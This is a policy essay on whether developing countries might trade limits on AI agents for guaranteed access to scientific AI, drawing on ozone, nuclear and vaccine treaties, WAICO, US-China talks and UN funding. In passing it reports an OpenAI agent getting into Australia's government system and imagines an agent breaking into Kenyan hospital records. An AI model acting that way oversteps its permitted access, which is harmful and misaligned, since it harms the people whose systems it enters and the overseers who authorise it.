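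Developed countries stopped using CFCs in 1996, apart from a few exempted uses, and developing countries followed in 2010. Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. Some factories cheated, but researchers detected this by measuring the air, without needing permission to enter a factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply.

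The Protocol also has a clause much like the proposed scientific-AI exemption. Governments could ask to keep using CFCs if the use was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and no acceptable substitute existed. The main use approved was in asthma inhalers. Governments had to apply for specific quantities for specific years, and the parties approved less as companies developed inhalers without CFCs.

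A similar clause for methyl bromide, a pesticide, worked less well. Developed countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, but the parties let American users, mostly farmers, keep using more than a third of what the country had used in 1991. Unlike the exemption for inhalers, which helped patients for a limited time, the one for strawberry growers mainly postponed the rule. Companies that develop AI agents would have at least as much reason to lobby for a wide definition of science.

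### Viruses and vaccines

In health agreements, developing countries are the ones with something that others need. When a dangerous new virus appears in a poor country, foreign laboratories want samples so that companies can develop vaccines, and the poor country wants some of the vaccine. These agreements trade access for access, and they test whether promises to supply products are kept.

In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to buy. Its refusal led members of the World Health Organization (WHO) to adopt the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011.

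Under the framework, countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic with the WHO's network of laboratories. A vaccine maker that wants samples must sign a contract with the WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can promise to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is made, or to reserve 10% for the WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also pay a total of $28 million a year, about half of the network's running costs.

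The WHO has signed such contracts with more than a dozen vaccine makers, and the annual payments have helped countries improve their laboratories and disease monitoring. But there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether a government would let a factory export a tenth of its vaccine while the country's own citizens waited. The framework also covers only influenza, so it didn't help countries get COVID-19 vaccines.

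In 2020, the WHO and its partners Gavi and CEPI set up COVAX to buy COVID-19 vaccines for many countries together. Donors were to pay for the doses for 92 poorer economies. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it delivered fewer than one billion. By then, only about 9% of Africans had received a full course. COVAX had delivered almost two billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, two years after the original deadline.

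Donors eventually committed more than $10 billion to COVAX, but rich countries had already bought most of the early vaccine supply. These countries could join COVAX and still make their own deals with manufacturers. Canada ordered about ten doses per person, including options. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, the Serum Institute. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government halted most exports, and COVAX lost its main source of vaccine for months.

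Some doses were hard to use. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mostly because they were about to expire. Many clinics also lacked refrigerators and staff. COVAX still probably saved millions of lives, and many recipients would have got fewer doses without it. But the rich countries that funded it accepted no limit on their own purchases.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

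The World Health Assembly tried to fix this by adopting a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. Manufacturers that take part would make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Out of a billion doses, poorer countries could expect 200 million, at least 100 million of them free.

Governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and they can't sign the Pandemic Agreement until they adopt that annex. It was due in May 2026, but negotiators agreed that month that they needed more time (WHO, 2026), and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. On 13 November 2026, they recommitted to finishing in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

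The main dispute is how firmly to bind companies. More than 80 states, many of them African, submitted draft contracts in December 2025 (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The annex could include complete standard contracts, or it could list minimum requirements and let the WHO negotiate with each manufacturer later. The second option would give a company more room to bargain, especially if it had the only good vaccine.

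The Africa Group and the European Union each proposed a pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system in July. Both want binding contracts and a WHO-coordinated laboratory network. They differ over where to keep samples and data, what conditions to attach to sharing them, and when a company starts to owe something in return. In September, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and whether to leave out influenza, which already has its own framework (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

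People close to the talks disagree about the delay. One of the agreement's architects warned in September that the delay could harm the process, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). Some delegations told Ramakrishnan that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. A poor country that signs a weak annex may have to accept its terms for decades, but if a pandemic begins before an annex is adopted, that country has no agreed share of vaccines.

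A more basic objection is that viruses give developing countries little leverage. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) points out that companies can often get a pathogen from another source. It may also be technically impractical to prove which sample or genetic sequence a company used. Love would tie the duty to share to the authorisation and sale of the finished product, where governments have more power over manufacturers.

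This is a sensible way to bind companies, but it gives the power to the governments with the largest markets. A vaccine maker can't ignore American or European regulators, but it could probably do without sales in Malawi. The proposal therefore works only if rich countries agree to make companies share with poor countries. The same problem limits Mottley's plan to make AI companies accept safety rules as a condition of sale in Barbados.

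### The cases compared with AI

The ozone treaty did best on all four points in the table. It was the only arrangement with both assured funding and binding limits on powerful countries.

| Arrangement | Could outsiders tell permitted from forbidden use? | Was funding assured? | Could members exclude those who refused? | Did the strong accept limits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear treaty | Partly, through inspections | No, aid depends on voluntary payments | From much nuclear trade, but not from IAEA aid | They promised to negotiate but kept their weapons |
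| Montreal Protocol | Yes, in most cases | Yes, in three-year budgets | Yes, through trade bans | Yes, and they acted first |
| Influenza framework | It forbids no technology, but contracts govern use of samples | Yes, for preparation; vaccine supply is untested | Only from samples | Companies promised doses in advance |
| COVAX | It had no forbidden use | No, much of the money came late | No | No |
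| Pandemic Agreement | It forbids no technology, but use of data is hard to trace | Not settled | Not settled | In principle, but it isn't in force |

AI is much closer to nuclear technology than to CFCs in how hard it is to tell its uses apart. A chemist can identify a CFC from a sample of gas, whatever its owner says it is for. But the same general model can answer a nurse's questions or run an agent, much as the same reactor can serve researchers or produce plutonium for a bomb. The exceptions are task-specific tools such as X-ray software, which resemble the IAEA's radiotherapy machines.

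The nuclear analogy does not hold for inspection. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a country's records to see whether any is missing. Copying a model's parameters leaves the original in place, so a similar check would not detect it. Inspectors might do better by monitoring large data centres, which need specialised chips and a lot of electricity, but this would not detect a small agent running on a few machines.

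**Funding** was easier to agree for CFCs because companies had developed substitutes. The fund could add up the cost of new equipment and coolant, and customers still had working refrigerators. No substitute does everything an AI agent does. A country that accepted limits on agents would lose economic growth rather than pay for a conversion, and estimates of that loss vary so widely that donors and recipients would struggle to agree on a sum.

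Developing countries also have less bargaining power than China and India had in 1990. Those two could have undone the ozone treaty just by supplying their households with refrigerators that used CFCs. Most countries in the Group of 77 can't build a frontier agent, so companies and rich governments have less reason to offer them something in return for restraint. India may come to matter more as an AI developer.

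Countries that refuse limits on AI agents could be denied chips, which come from few suppliers, but not open models that people have already downloaded. A ban on supplying medical AI would mostly hurt patients, whereas the ozone trade bans hurt refrigerator exporters, who could escape them by complying.

The ozone treaty's biggest advantage was that powerful countries accepted limits too. Americans and Europeans stopped using CFCs 14 years before developing countries had to, so nobody could seriously say the treaty protected rich countries' lead. An AI agreement without the United States would ask countries with no frontier models to accept limits that the leading country had rejected. That would be even less equal than the NPT, since the nuclear powers at least promised to negotiate on disarmament.

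A limit on AI agents could be fairer than the NPT if it applied first to the most capable developers. The NPT permanently divides countries by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. A limit based on capability would treat an American and an Indian company alike once they built equally powerful agents.

The comparison with vaccines fails mainly because vaccines are scarce. A dose sent to Ghana can't also go to Canada, but a company can copy a crop-disease program for both countries at almost no cost. Access is still scarce when a model needs a lot of computing power to run. If a health ministry depends on servers in another country, that country's government could cut off its access in an emergency as quickly as India stopped vaccine exports in 2021.

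## When would a government accept?

A government has reason to join an agreement limiting AI agents if joining brings its country at least as much as it gives up. As a formula, it should join if

qB + X + ΔpL ≥ G

where

- B is the value of the promised access, beyond what the country could get anyway
- q is the chance that the access arrives
- X is what the country would lose by staying outside, for example through trade penalties like those in the ozone treaty
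- L is what the country would lose in an AI catastrophe, and Δp is how much its own joining lowers the chance of one
- G is the gain from agents that the country gives up by joining.

B, X and G are yearly amounts, and Δp is the drop in the chance of a catastrophe in any one year.

### An invented case

Take a country with a $50 billion economy. Suppose the promised scientific AI is worth $800 million a year to it, staying outside would cost it $100 million, and it would give up $600 million from agents. In billions, B = 0.8, X = 0.1 and G = 0.6. (This value of G is about halfway between the low and high estimates given earlier for an economy of that size.)

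The catastrophe term hardly matters for a country this small. If a catastrophe cost the country ten years' output, or $500 billion, and its joining lowered the yearly chance of one by one in a million, ΔpL would be worth $500,000 a year. Leaving that term out, the condition becomes 0.8q + 0.1 ≥ 0.6, so the government should accept if it thinks the chance that the promise will be kept, q, is at least 62.5%. A health minister who remembers COVAX, which delivered less than half of the promised vaccine doses on time, may well think the chance is lower.

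Suppose the country can get half of the promised access without the bargain, perhaps because a foundation has published the models. B includes only what the bargain adds, so it falls to 0.4. Even if the government were certain to receive the other half, it would gain 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 it gives up, so no promise would be reliable enough for it to accept.

The result depends heavily on G, which nobody knows well:

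| Yearly gain given up (G) | Lowest acceptable q if B is $800 million | Lowest acceptable q if B is $400 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $170 million | 9% | 18% |
| $600 million | 62.5% | None is high enough |
| $1 billion | None is high enough | None is high enough |

A government would accept limits on AI agents in return for almost any promise of access to scientific AI if agents would add little to its economy. Such access can't make up for losing agents that would add a lot.

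Openly shared scientific AI is a weak bargaining chip. Biologists anywhere can already look up AlphaFold's protein structures for free, so no supplier can ask for anything in return for them. Computing time, laboratory equipment and salaries keep their value in a negotiation because they cost money each time someone provides them.

The formula also assumes that a government adds up gains and losses for the whole country, which few governments do. Most of the gains from agents would come years from now, and a minister who faces an election in two years may give them little weight. That makes acceptance more likely, if clinics get their software before the vote. But the formula has no term for a say in the rules, which Barbados and DR Congo care about more than software. One could add it to the left-hand side only if the agreement offers it.

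### Waiting for the United States and China

G, the gain a country gives up by joining, depends on what the leading AI countries have already done. If the United States and China had limited the development of agents, there would be few new agents to buy, and the country would lose most of the gain whether it joined or not. If it would lose 80% of the $600 million anyway, joining would cost it only $120 million, and q would need to be just 2.5% with the original B, or 5% if half the access is free.

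If neither power has accepted limits, joining costs a government the full $600 million, and neighbours that stay out can use the agents it has renounced. So the government does best to wait. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use developing countries' support to press Washington, because that support costs the most to give before Washington has accepted limits.

Countries that could host AI developers are an exception. Once the big powers limit agents, companies that want to keep building them will look for another host country and may pay well for it. For a country like Argentina, which already courts companies that operate with agents, G could rise after everyone else joins.

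X could also be negative, because the US government might punish countries for signing a limit it opposes. It has used chips as a diplomatic reward before. The United States relaxed its AI chip curbs on the United Arab Emirates after Emirati support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline that appeared with MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. If joining cost our invented country $100 million in lost favours, instead of saving it $100 million in penalties, q would have to be at least 87.5%.

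A small country has slightly more reason to accept if others join with it. If a hundred small countries joined and together lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe by one in 10,000, each would gain $50 million a year from the lower risk alone. But each would gain almost as much by letting the other 99 join without it. A treaty could discourage this by taking effect only after a set number of countries have ratified it, so that a government that holds back risks losing the treaty's benefits.

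### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China offers the most organised alternative. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Some others signed later. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, lists 37 members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa, but not India, Nigeria, Bangladesh or Argentina.

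The organisation is not fully running yet. In November, China became the first of the 38 founding members at the time to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement takes effect once three members ratify it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, points out that WAICO could therefore start with only three members, with two making a quorum, and that its future will be in doubt if membership stays low.

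A government gives up very little by joining WAICO. Any state can apply, the agreement sets no criteria, and a member can leave with a year's notice. Members pay an annual contribution that may depend on their level of development, and WAICO can also take money from companies and individuals or earn it from projects. The functions Magliveras lists include matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, building capacity, coordinating technical standards and supporting open-source AI. WAICO is also meant to address AI risks, but none of its functions limits agents or frontier development. Magliveras thinks it could produce binding rules one day. Its Council decides by consensus where possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority, so members that want to build agents would have a good chance of blocking a rule against agents.

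At a conference in Shanghai the next day, China's president, Xi Jinping, promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). He also promised AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and access for 30 countries to MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. A Chinese government plan published the same day also covers access to computing power and data, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

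The training offer is small. If the 130 or so countries in the Group of 77 shared the places equally, each could send fewer than eight people a year. MAZU matters more for the bargain because it is the sort of scientific tool that an exemption would protect, and Xi did not ask for any concessions on agents in return. A government that already gets storm warnings from China, or monsoon forecasts from the Chicago researchers, will not give up much for another forecasting system.

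China also proposes to help other countries use agents. At the same conference, its internet regulator proposed an international initiative on common standards, infrastructure, data protection and safety measures for agents (CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*). The initiative includes support for developing economies, according to MLex's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for trusted, interoperable AI agents* (2026). China's offers reduce B, because countries can get scientific AI without the bargain, and they may raise G, because a country that accepted a strict limit might have to turn down Chinese agents.

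WAICO members can still support limits. The leaders of three members, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call for Control. Geo News reports that Pakistan's foreign minister, Dar, praised WAICO as a concrete step in the same speech where he discussed pacing. These governments seem to be collecting offers from everyone, which is sensible as long as no offer requires them to refuse the others.

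How much WAICO will deliver is uncertain. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of experts' comments on the Shanghai conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls its offer "more attractive than most" for countries that can't afford the best American models. But she adds that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies have not been very successful. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of lending for infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese standards. A country that joins to avoid depending on American companies could become dependent on Chinese ones.

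### Open models, American exports and national programmes

Open-weight models are an even harder offer to compete with, since anyone can download them without joining anything. During the Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) cites the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill as saying that researchers and developers in all of Africa have fewer than 1,000 graphics processors available to them. One copy of Kimi K3 could occupy several per cent of those processors.

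A free model therefore removes only part of B. Smaller models can run on a laptop or even a phone, so a clinic that uses them doesn't need a supplier's data centre. But a university that wants to run the largest models still needs someone to pay for the chips.

The supply of free models may not last. Schaefer writes that Chinese companies might stop releasing their best ones because rising training costs increase their need for revenue and because more powerful models are more dangerous to release. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, also writing in the forum, mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access, though it isn't clear whether the motive is safety or fear of leaking know-how. For now, Xi supports open source. If the releases stopped, models already downloaded would keep working but fall further behind newer ones each year, making guaranteed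 access gradually more valuable.

The United States would rather sell AI to other countries than share it. In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to promote export packages that combine American chips, cloud services, models and applications. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios, his science adviser, presented this as "real AI sovereignty", in which countries build their own AI on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*. Buyers would still depend on American suppliers and export rules. But the offer doesn't require them to limit agents, and a country that can pay would get far more than scientific AI.

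Some countries are also building AI at home. Brazil announced a national AI plan in 2024 worth 23 billion reais over four years, or about $4 billion, more than the UN hopes to raise for its Global Fund for all developing countries. India's government has spent heavily to subsidise computing power for Indian developers and researchers. Such programmes lower B because they supply some of the tools a deal would offer, and they raise G because a limit on agents could apply to companies the government has just paid to create. Both countries still import their most advanced chips, so this outside option partly depends on the American one.

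Some countries have much better access to these alternatives than others. India, Brazil and the Gulf states can buy, build or bargain for most of what a scientific-AI guarantee would give them. Malawi can download a model but can't afford to run a large one, and no exporter will offer it generous terms to win its business. The countries that would value the guarantee most generally have the least to offer in return.

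### What developing countries can offer

The most obvious thing developing countries could offer is their votes. They have a large majority in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on AI are only recommendations. The Security Council can pass binding decisions, but these take nine votes out of 15, so the five permanent members need at least four elected ones. Liberia is an elected member, and in September its ambassador, Lewis Brown, seemed open to Council action. He said that the Council could not wait for a collapse before organising a defence, though he warned against both over-regulation and under-regulation (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)). Even with the elected members' support, either the United States or China could veto a limit on agents.

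Votes also confer legitimacy, which matters even without legal force. According to Mills, a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, nearly all from the Global South, had no part in the main international AI governance initiatives. While that remains true, opponents of a limit can dismiss it as the work of a rich countries' club. That accusation would be much less convincing if Brazil, Kenya and Pakistan had helped write the limit. It is hard to say how much this would change what a company in California does.

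Developing countries could also refuse to host developers who move abroad to escape a limit, but this would work only if almost all of them refused. If 20 countries had enough electricity and political stability to host a large AI developer, and each independently had a 95% chance of turning it away, the chance that all 20 would do so would be only 36%. The last few holdouts could also charge the most, because the developer would have nowhere else to go.

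A developer relocating to avoid the limits would also need to bring its chips, and the United States can already stop many of those shipments. A government's refusal to host the developer is therefore a backup, and matters most in countries that already have chips. Malaysia has attracted many large data centres, so its cooperation would do more to prevent evasion than that of a country with none, and it could reasonably ask for more in return.

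**Minerals** provide less leverage than they seem to. DR Congo mines around 70% of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 it suspended exports for several months, which helped to more than double the price. But most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and phones, so a cutoff would disrupt battery makers long before it slowed the training of an AI agent. It would also hurt China first, because Chinese companies own many of the mines and refine most of the metal.

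Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, show what makes a threat to restrict exports effective. China restricted exports of them in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and the United States was still asking for shipments to return to appropriate levels at a summit in September 2026, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree*. China had this leverage because it dominates both mining and processing, and no African country is in that position yet.

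Developing countries have more influence as markets, because American and Chinese suppliers are competing for them. India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria together have more than two billion people. Most spend little on AI today, but a company that loses them now may not win them back. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina forum that China's leaders have more reason to show they take AI safety seriously in markets where adoption will affect the competition with American companies. If she is right, large developing countries could get suppliers from both countries to promise safer products by asking each what it will do that the other won't.

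They could do this without any bargain over scientific AI, by setting conditions of sale like those Mottley wants for Barbados. But the conditions would apply only to products sold in their countries, so a company could comply in Indonesia and continue developing a more capable agent in its laboratory.

### The American and Chinese positions

The Trump administration has ruled out the kind of institution that would normally run such a bargain. "We totally reject global governance of AI", Kratsios said in New Delhi, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that bureaucracies and central control would hinder a brighter future with AI, and he held to the same position at the Security Council in September. A promise of African votes is unlikely to persuade the administration, because it objects to the forum where those votes would be cast.

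But American officials have accepted some agreements about dangerous AI. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* reports that the US and China agreed in May to hold talks on AI. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' accounts of the September deal. The accounts are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI".

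The deal is narrow. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders ended their meeting without a formal AI agreement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before they are deployed and how to keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). That could lead to common safety tests. But a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

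The arrangement excludes other countries. If an American agent broke into hospital records in Kenya, China would be warned through the channel but Kenya would not. Even Australia, an American ally, learned only months afterwards that an OpenAI agent had got into its government system, according to The News International. A right to prompt warnings would be a very small burden on the two powers and would help every country that uses computers. Developing countries could ask for it whether or not they accept limits on agents.

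China's position is closer to what developing countries say they want. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council about "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity". He also wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight. In Shanghai, Xi called for AI to stay under human control and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes this is the first known time Xi has mentioned loss of control over AI specifically. She doubts this means he shares the worries of AI safety researchers, since Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control or cybersecurity.

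None of these statements supports limiting agents. Chinese regulators issued guidelines in May 2026 to promote agents as well as regulate them (Yang 2026, *China issues guidelines to regulate, promote AI agents*). Lu notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the large general models that developers use to build agents and other products. Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", by which he probably meant American chip controls. He would find it hard to accept a worldwide limit that depended on those controls.

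The Group of 77 usually speaks jointly with China, so it can't easily promise to vote as a bloc for a limit that China rejects. Individual members could still support such a limit, and some have backed oversight of frontier models by signing the Call for Control.

### Whether a limit needs the South's support

Developing countries' support is not enough to limit frontier agents, because American and Chinese companies control most of the computing power and do most of the frontier development. If every member of the Group of 77 except the few with large AI industries signed a treaty, those companies could carry on as before.

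Limits could begin without developing countries' agreement, because two governments could slow most frontier development by themselves. The incident channel suggests that these two prefer to deal with each other directly. Developing countries might help persuade them to negotiate by voting for a limit or making it a condition of sale. But the United States has ignored large UN majorities on many subjects, so this pressure can't be relied on.

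Support from the South is therefore helpful now, mainly because it would make a limit fairer and harder to evade, and it could become necessary later. Suppose each year developers need only a third as much computing power as the year before to build an agent of a given capability. An agent that takes 100,000 chips to build today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Many more countries could host that many chips, including some that the United States and China would find hard to pressure. A limit that only those two enforced would gradually stop working.

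Some countries would matter far more than others to enforcing a limit on AI agents. India has engineers and a large market, the Gulf states have money and energy, and Malaysia has data centres. A negotiator who cared only about enforcement would make generous offers to perhaps ten such countries and ignore the rest. But those countries have good alternatives, so X-ray software and crop models would not be enough to secure their cooperation. They would want chips, investment and a share in decisions. Guaranteed access to scientific AI might be reason enough for Malawi to accept a limit, but its acceptance would do little to stop anyone building agents. The case for supplying Malawi therefore has to rest mostly on how the AI would help patients and farmers there.

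## How could access be made a guarantee?

In the invented case above, a government should accept limits on agents only if it thinks the promised access has at least a 62.5% chance of arriving. Governments have little reason to be that confident now, because nobody appears to have pledged money to the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI, and the easiest way to supply scientific AI is as an online service that a company or a foreign government can cut off. Suppliers could make the promise more believable by paying early and handing over tools they can't take back, although the tools that are safest to hand over are mostly ones that countries can already get.

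### Why the promise is hard to believe

The two sides would keep their promises at different times. A country can sign a treaty in a day, but its hospitals need help for decades. Once the supplier has the signature, it has less to gain by paying for that help.

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. American officials objected that parts of the deal would expire and that it didn't cover missiles. But a diplomat considering a promise of access to AI will notice that a change of president was enough to end the sanctions relief.

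Access can also stop for reasons unrelated to the recipient. In January 2025 the US government froze most foreign aid, and FEWS NET, a famine-warning service it funded, went offline for months. Relief agencies had used the service to decide where to send food.

Sanctions and company policy can have the same effect. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara. The refiner sued in Delhi and got its services back within days, but a district hospital can't easily sue Microsoft. A year earlier, OpenAI blocked software developers in China from using its models because China was not on its own list of supported countries.

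A small yearly risk of losing access adds up. A service with a 5% chance of being permanently cut off each year has a 40% chance of being cut off within ten years.

### Four ways to deliver scientific AI

| Route | Main cost | Who can switch it off | Skills the country needs | Remaining control over misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted access | A fee for each use | The supplier or its government | Few, mainly staff who can use and check the tool | Strong, because the supplier can see and block uses |
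| Downloadable weights | Staff, and computers for larger models | Nobody abroad, though updates can stop | Engineers to install, test and adapt the model | Almost none after the download |
| Shared regional compute | Chips, electricity and buildings | The host country; chip exporters can refuse replacements | A central team, and researchers in each country | Moderate, if the operator checks users and their work |
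| Money for local programmes | Salaries, data and equipment | Donors, at the next budget | The most, though the money can pay for training | Grant terms and the country's own laws |

With hosted access, a clinic sends data to a supplier's servers and gets an answer. This is cheap at first. The model cost four cents per patient in the Nairobi trial, so at that price a country with 20 million clinic visits a year would pay $800,000 annually. The supplier can cut off anyone who misuses the service, but it can just as easily cut off users who have done nothing wrong, and it can raise the price once clinics depend on it.

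The poorest countries would probably rely on cloud services at first. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". For the bottom two tiers, it suggests a little local computing power supplemented by cloud services, because this costs less upfront. Countries could move to larger computers at home as they advanced. This makes financial sense, but the countries least able to cope with a cut-off would depend most on servers abroad.

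A country that downloads a model's weights (its trained parameters) avoids that danger, because the supplier can't take back the copy. Many task-specific tools run on an ordinary computer, so the main expense is staff to install, retrain and test them on local patients. But the supplier also can't control what anyone does with the copy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) urged governments to commit to open-weight models and suggested open licences with safeguards. Such a licence could forbid using a model to build an agent, but the owner would have to discover the breach and then sue in a foreign court.

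Several countries could also share a regional data centre. A centre with 1,000 AI chips would have more than researchers and developers in all of Africa have now. If each chip costs $50,000, including its share of servers, cooling and buildings, and everything is replaced after five years, this comes to $10 million a year. Electricity might add $2 million and staff $1.5 million, so ten countries could run the centre for $1.35 million each a year. These prices are rough assumptions.

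A model's supplier couldn't shut such a centre down, but the host country could deny its neighbours access in an emergency. The centre would also need new chips every few years, and the United States could refuse to license them.

Money for local programmes comes closest to what the Group of 77 asks for. A country could spend it on rain gauges, a regulator or a team that maintains its own crop models. Twenty engineers at $40,000 each would cost $800,000 a year, as much as the hosted service in the example above, and they would still be there if a foreign supplier withdrew. But donors could stop paying them at the next budget, and some would leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Some UN funds couldn't easily support such a team, because they don't always fund recipients outside the UN system.

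### Irrevocable access and enforcement

Recipients want access that nobody can take away, but enforcing the limit on agents requires that a country lose access if it breaks the limit. A supplier that hands everything over on the first day has nothing left to withhold if the recipient later breaks the limit. However, a recipient that depends on foreign servers could lose access because of a false accusation.

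A supplier gives up little by permanently handing over a tool like X-ray software, because cutting it off would mainly hurt patients and the software is hard to turn into an agent. Withholding chips, research grants and new versions of models works better as a penalty, because clinics can keep using the tools they have while the country falls further behind each year.

It is difficult to guarantee access while limiting agents when the model is a general one, such as the model behind a nurses' chatbot. A ministry that downloaded the model could build an agent on it, and a ministry that relied on the supplier's servers could lose the chatbot overnight.

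A regional centre could partly solve this. The supplier could deposit a copy of the model there, and the centre could run it for member countries without tools for taking action. The supplier couldn't switch the chatbot off, and users would never get the weights. But the supplier would be trusting a new institution to protect weights that spies and criminals want to steal, so it would probably offer only older models. Those might be enough for many clinics, since the Nairobi trial used a model that was already a year old.

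### The funding record

In a 2025 report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed starting the Global Fund with $1 billion to $3 billion to help a group of poorer countries over two to four years. He later asked for the full $3 billion. If the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $8 million a year for four years. That would pay for a good-sized team and a share of a regional data centre, but not for a data centre in every country.

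The report also suggests that the fund could close once it had met its goals. This might reassure donors, but a temporary fund can't guarantee access that hospitals will need for decades.

In July 2026 Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). By early December, the fund still didn't exist, and no government or company appeared to have publicly pledged money to it. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page, which tracks the financing commitment, marks the first milestone as completed, but that milestone was only to submit the 2025 report. Guterres's successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for the money.

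The UN does have a much smaller fund for digital cooperation, launched in 2023. Its donors, which include Germany, Saudi Arabia and the Gates Foundation, had committed a total of $8.6 million by March 2026, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). That is less than 0.3% of the Global Fund's target, but the smaller fund mostly supports coordination and standards and has never sought billions.

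The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, is a better guide to how voluntary funds perform. It received about $50 million in new pledges at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026 (Lee, *Adaptation Fund Mobilizes $50 Million*, 2026), against an annual target of at least $300 million. The United States and Britain pledged nothing new. Uganda's environment minister said her delegation was "begging for funds that are not forthcoming" (quoted in EconoTimes, *Adaptation Fund Gets $50.2 Million at COP31*, 2026).

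Some announcements are much larger, such as the $60 billion fund for Africa that a summit on AI in the continent resolved to create in 2025. But the United Nations report warned that it was unclear where the money for several recent announcements would come from. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have begun to implement their "AI 10 Billion" initiative, starting with five countries. But development banks mostly lend, so countries may have to repay part of what such initiatives raise.

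The Secretary-General's report looked for new sources of money, but most of its ideas depend on goodwill. For example, large technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions. The report cites the airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But passengers have to pay that charge where governments impose it, while a technology company could stop donating after a bad year.

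### The network of centres and public compute

The UN-supported network of capacity-building centres has made more progress than the fund. Saudi Arabia and Kenya started it, and 14 countries, including Brazil, China, India and Rwanda, had nominated institutions by February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). The Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) reports that representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed the network's cooperation framework in Geneva on 5 July.

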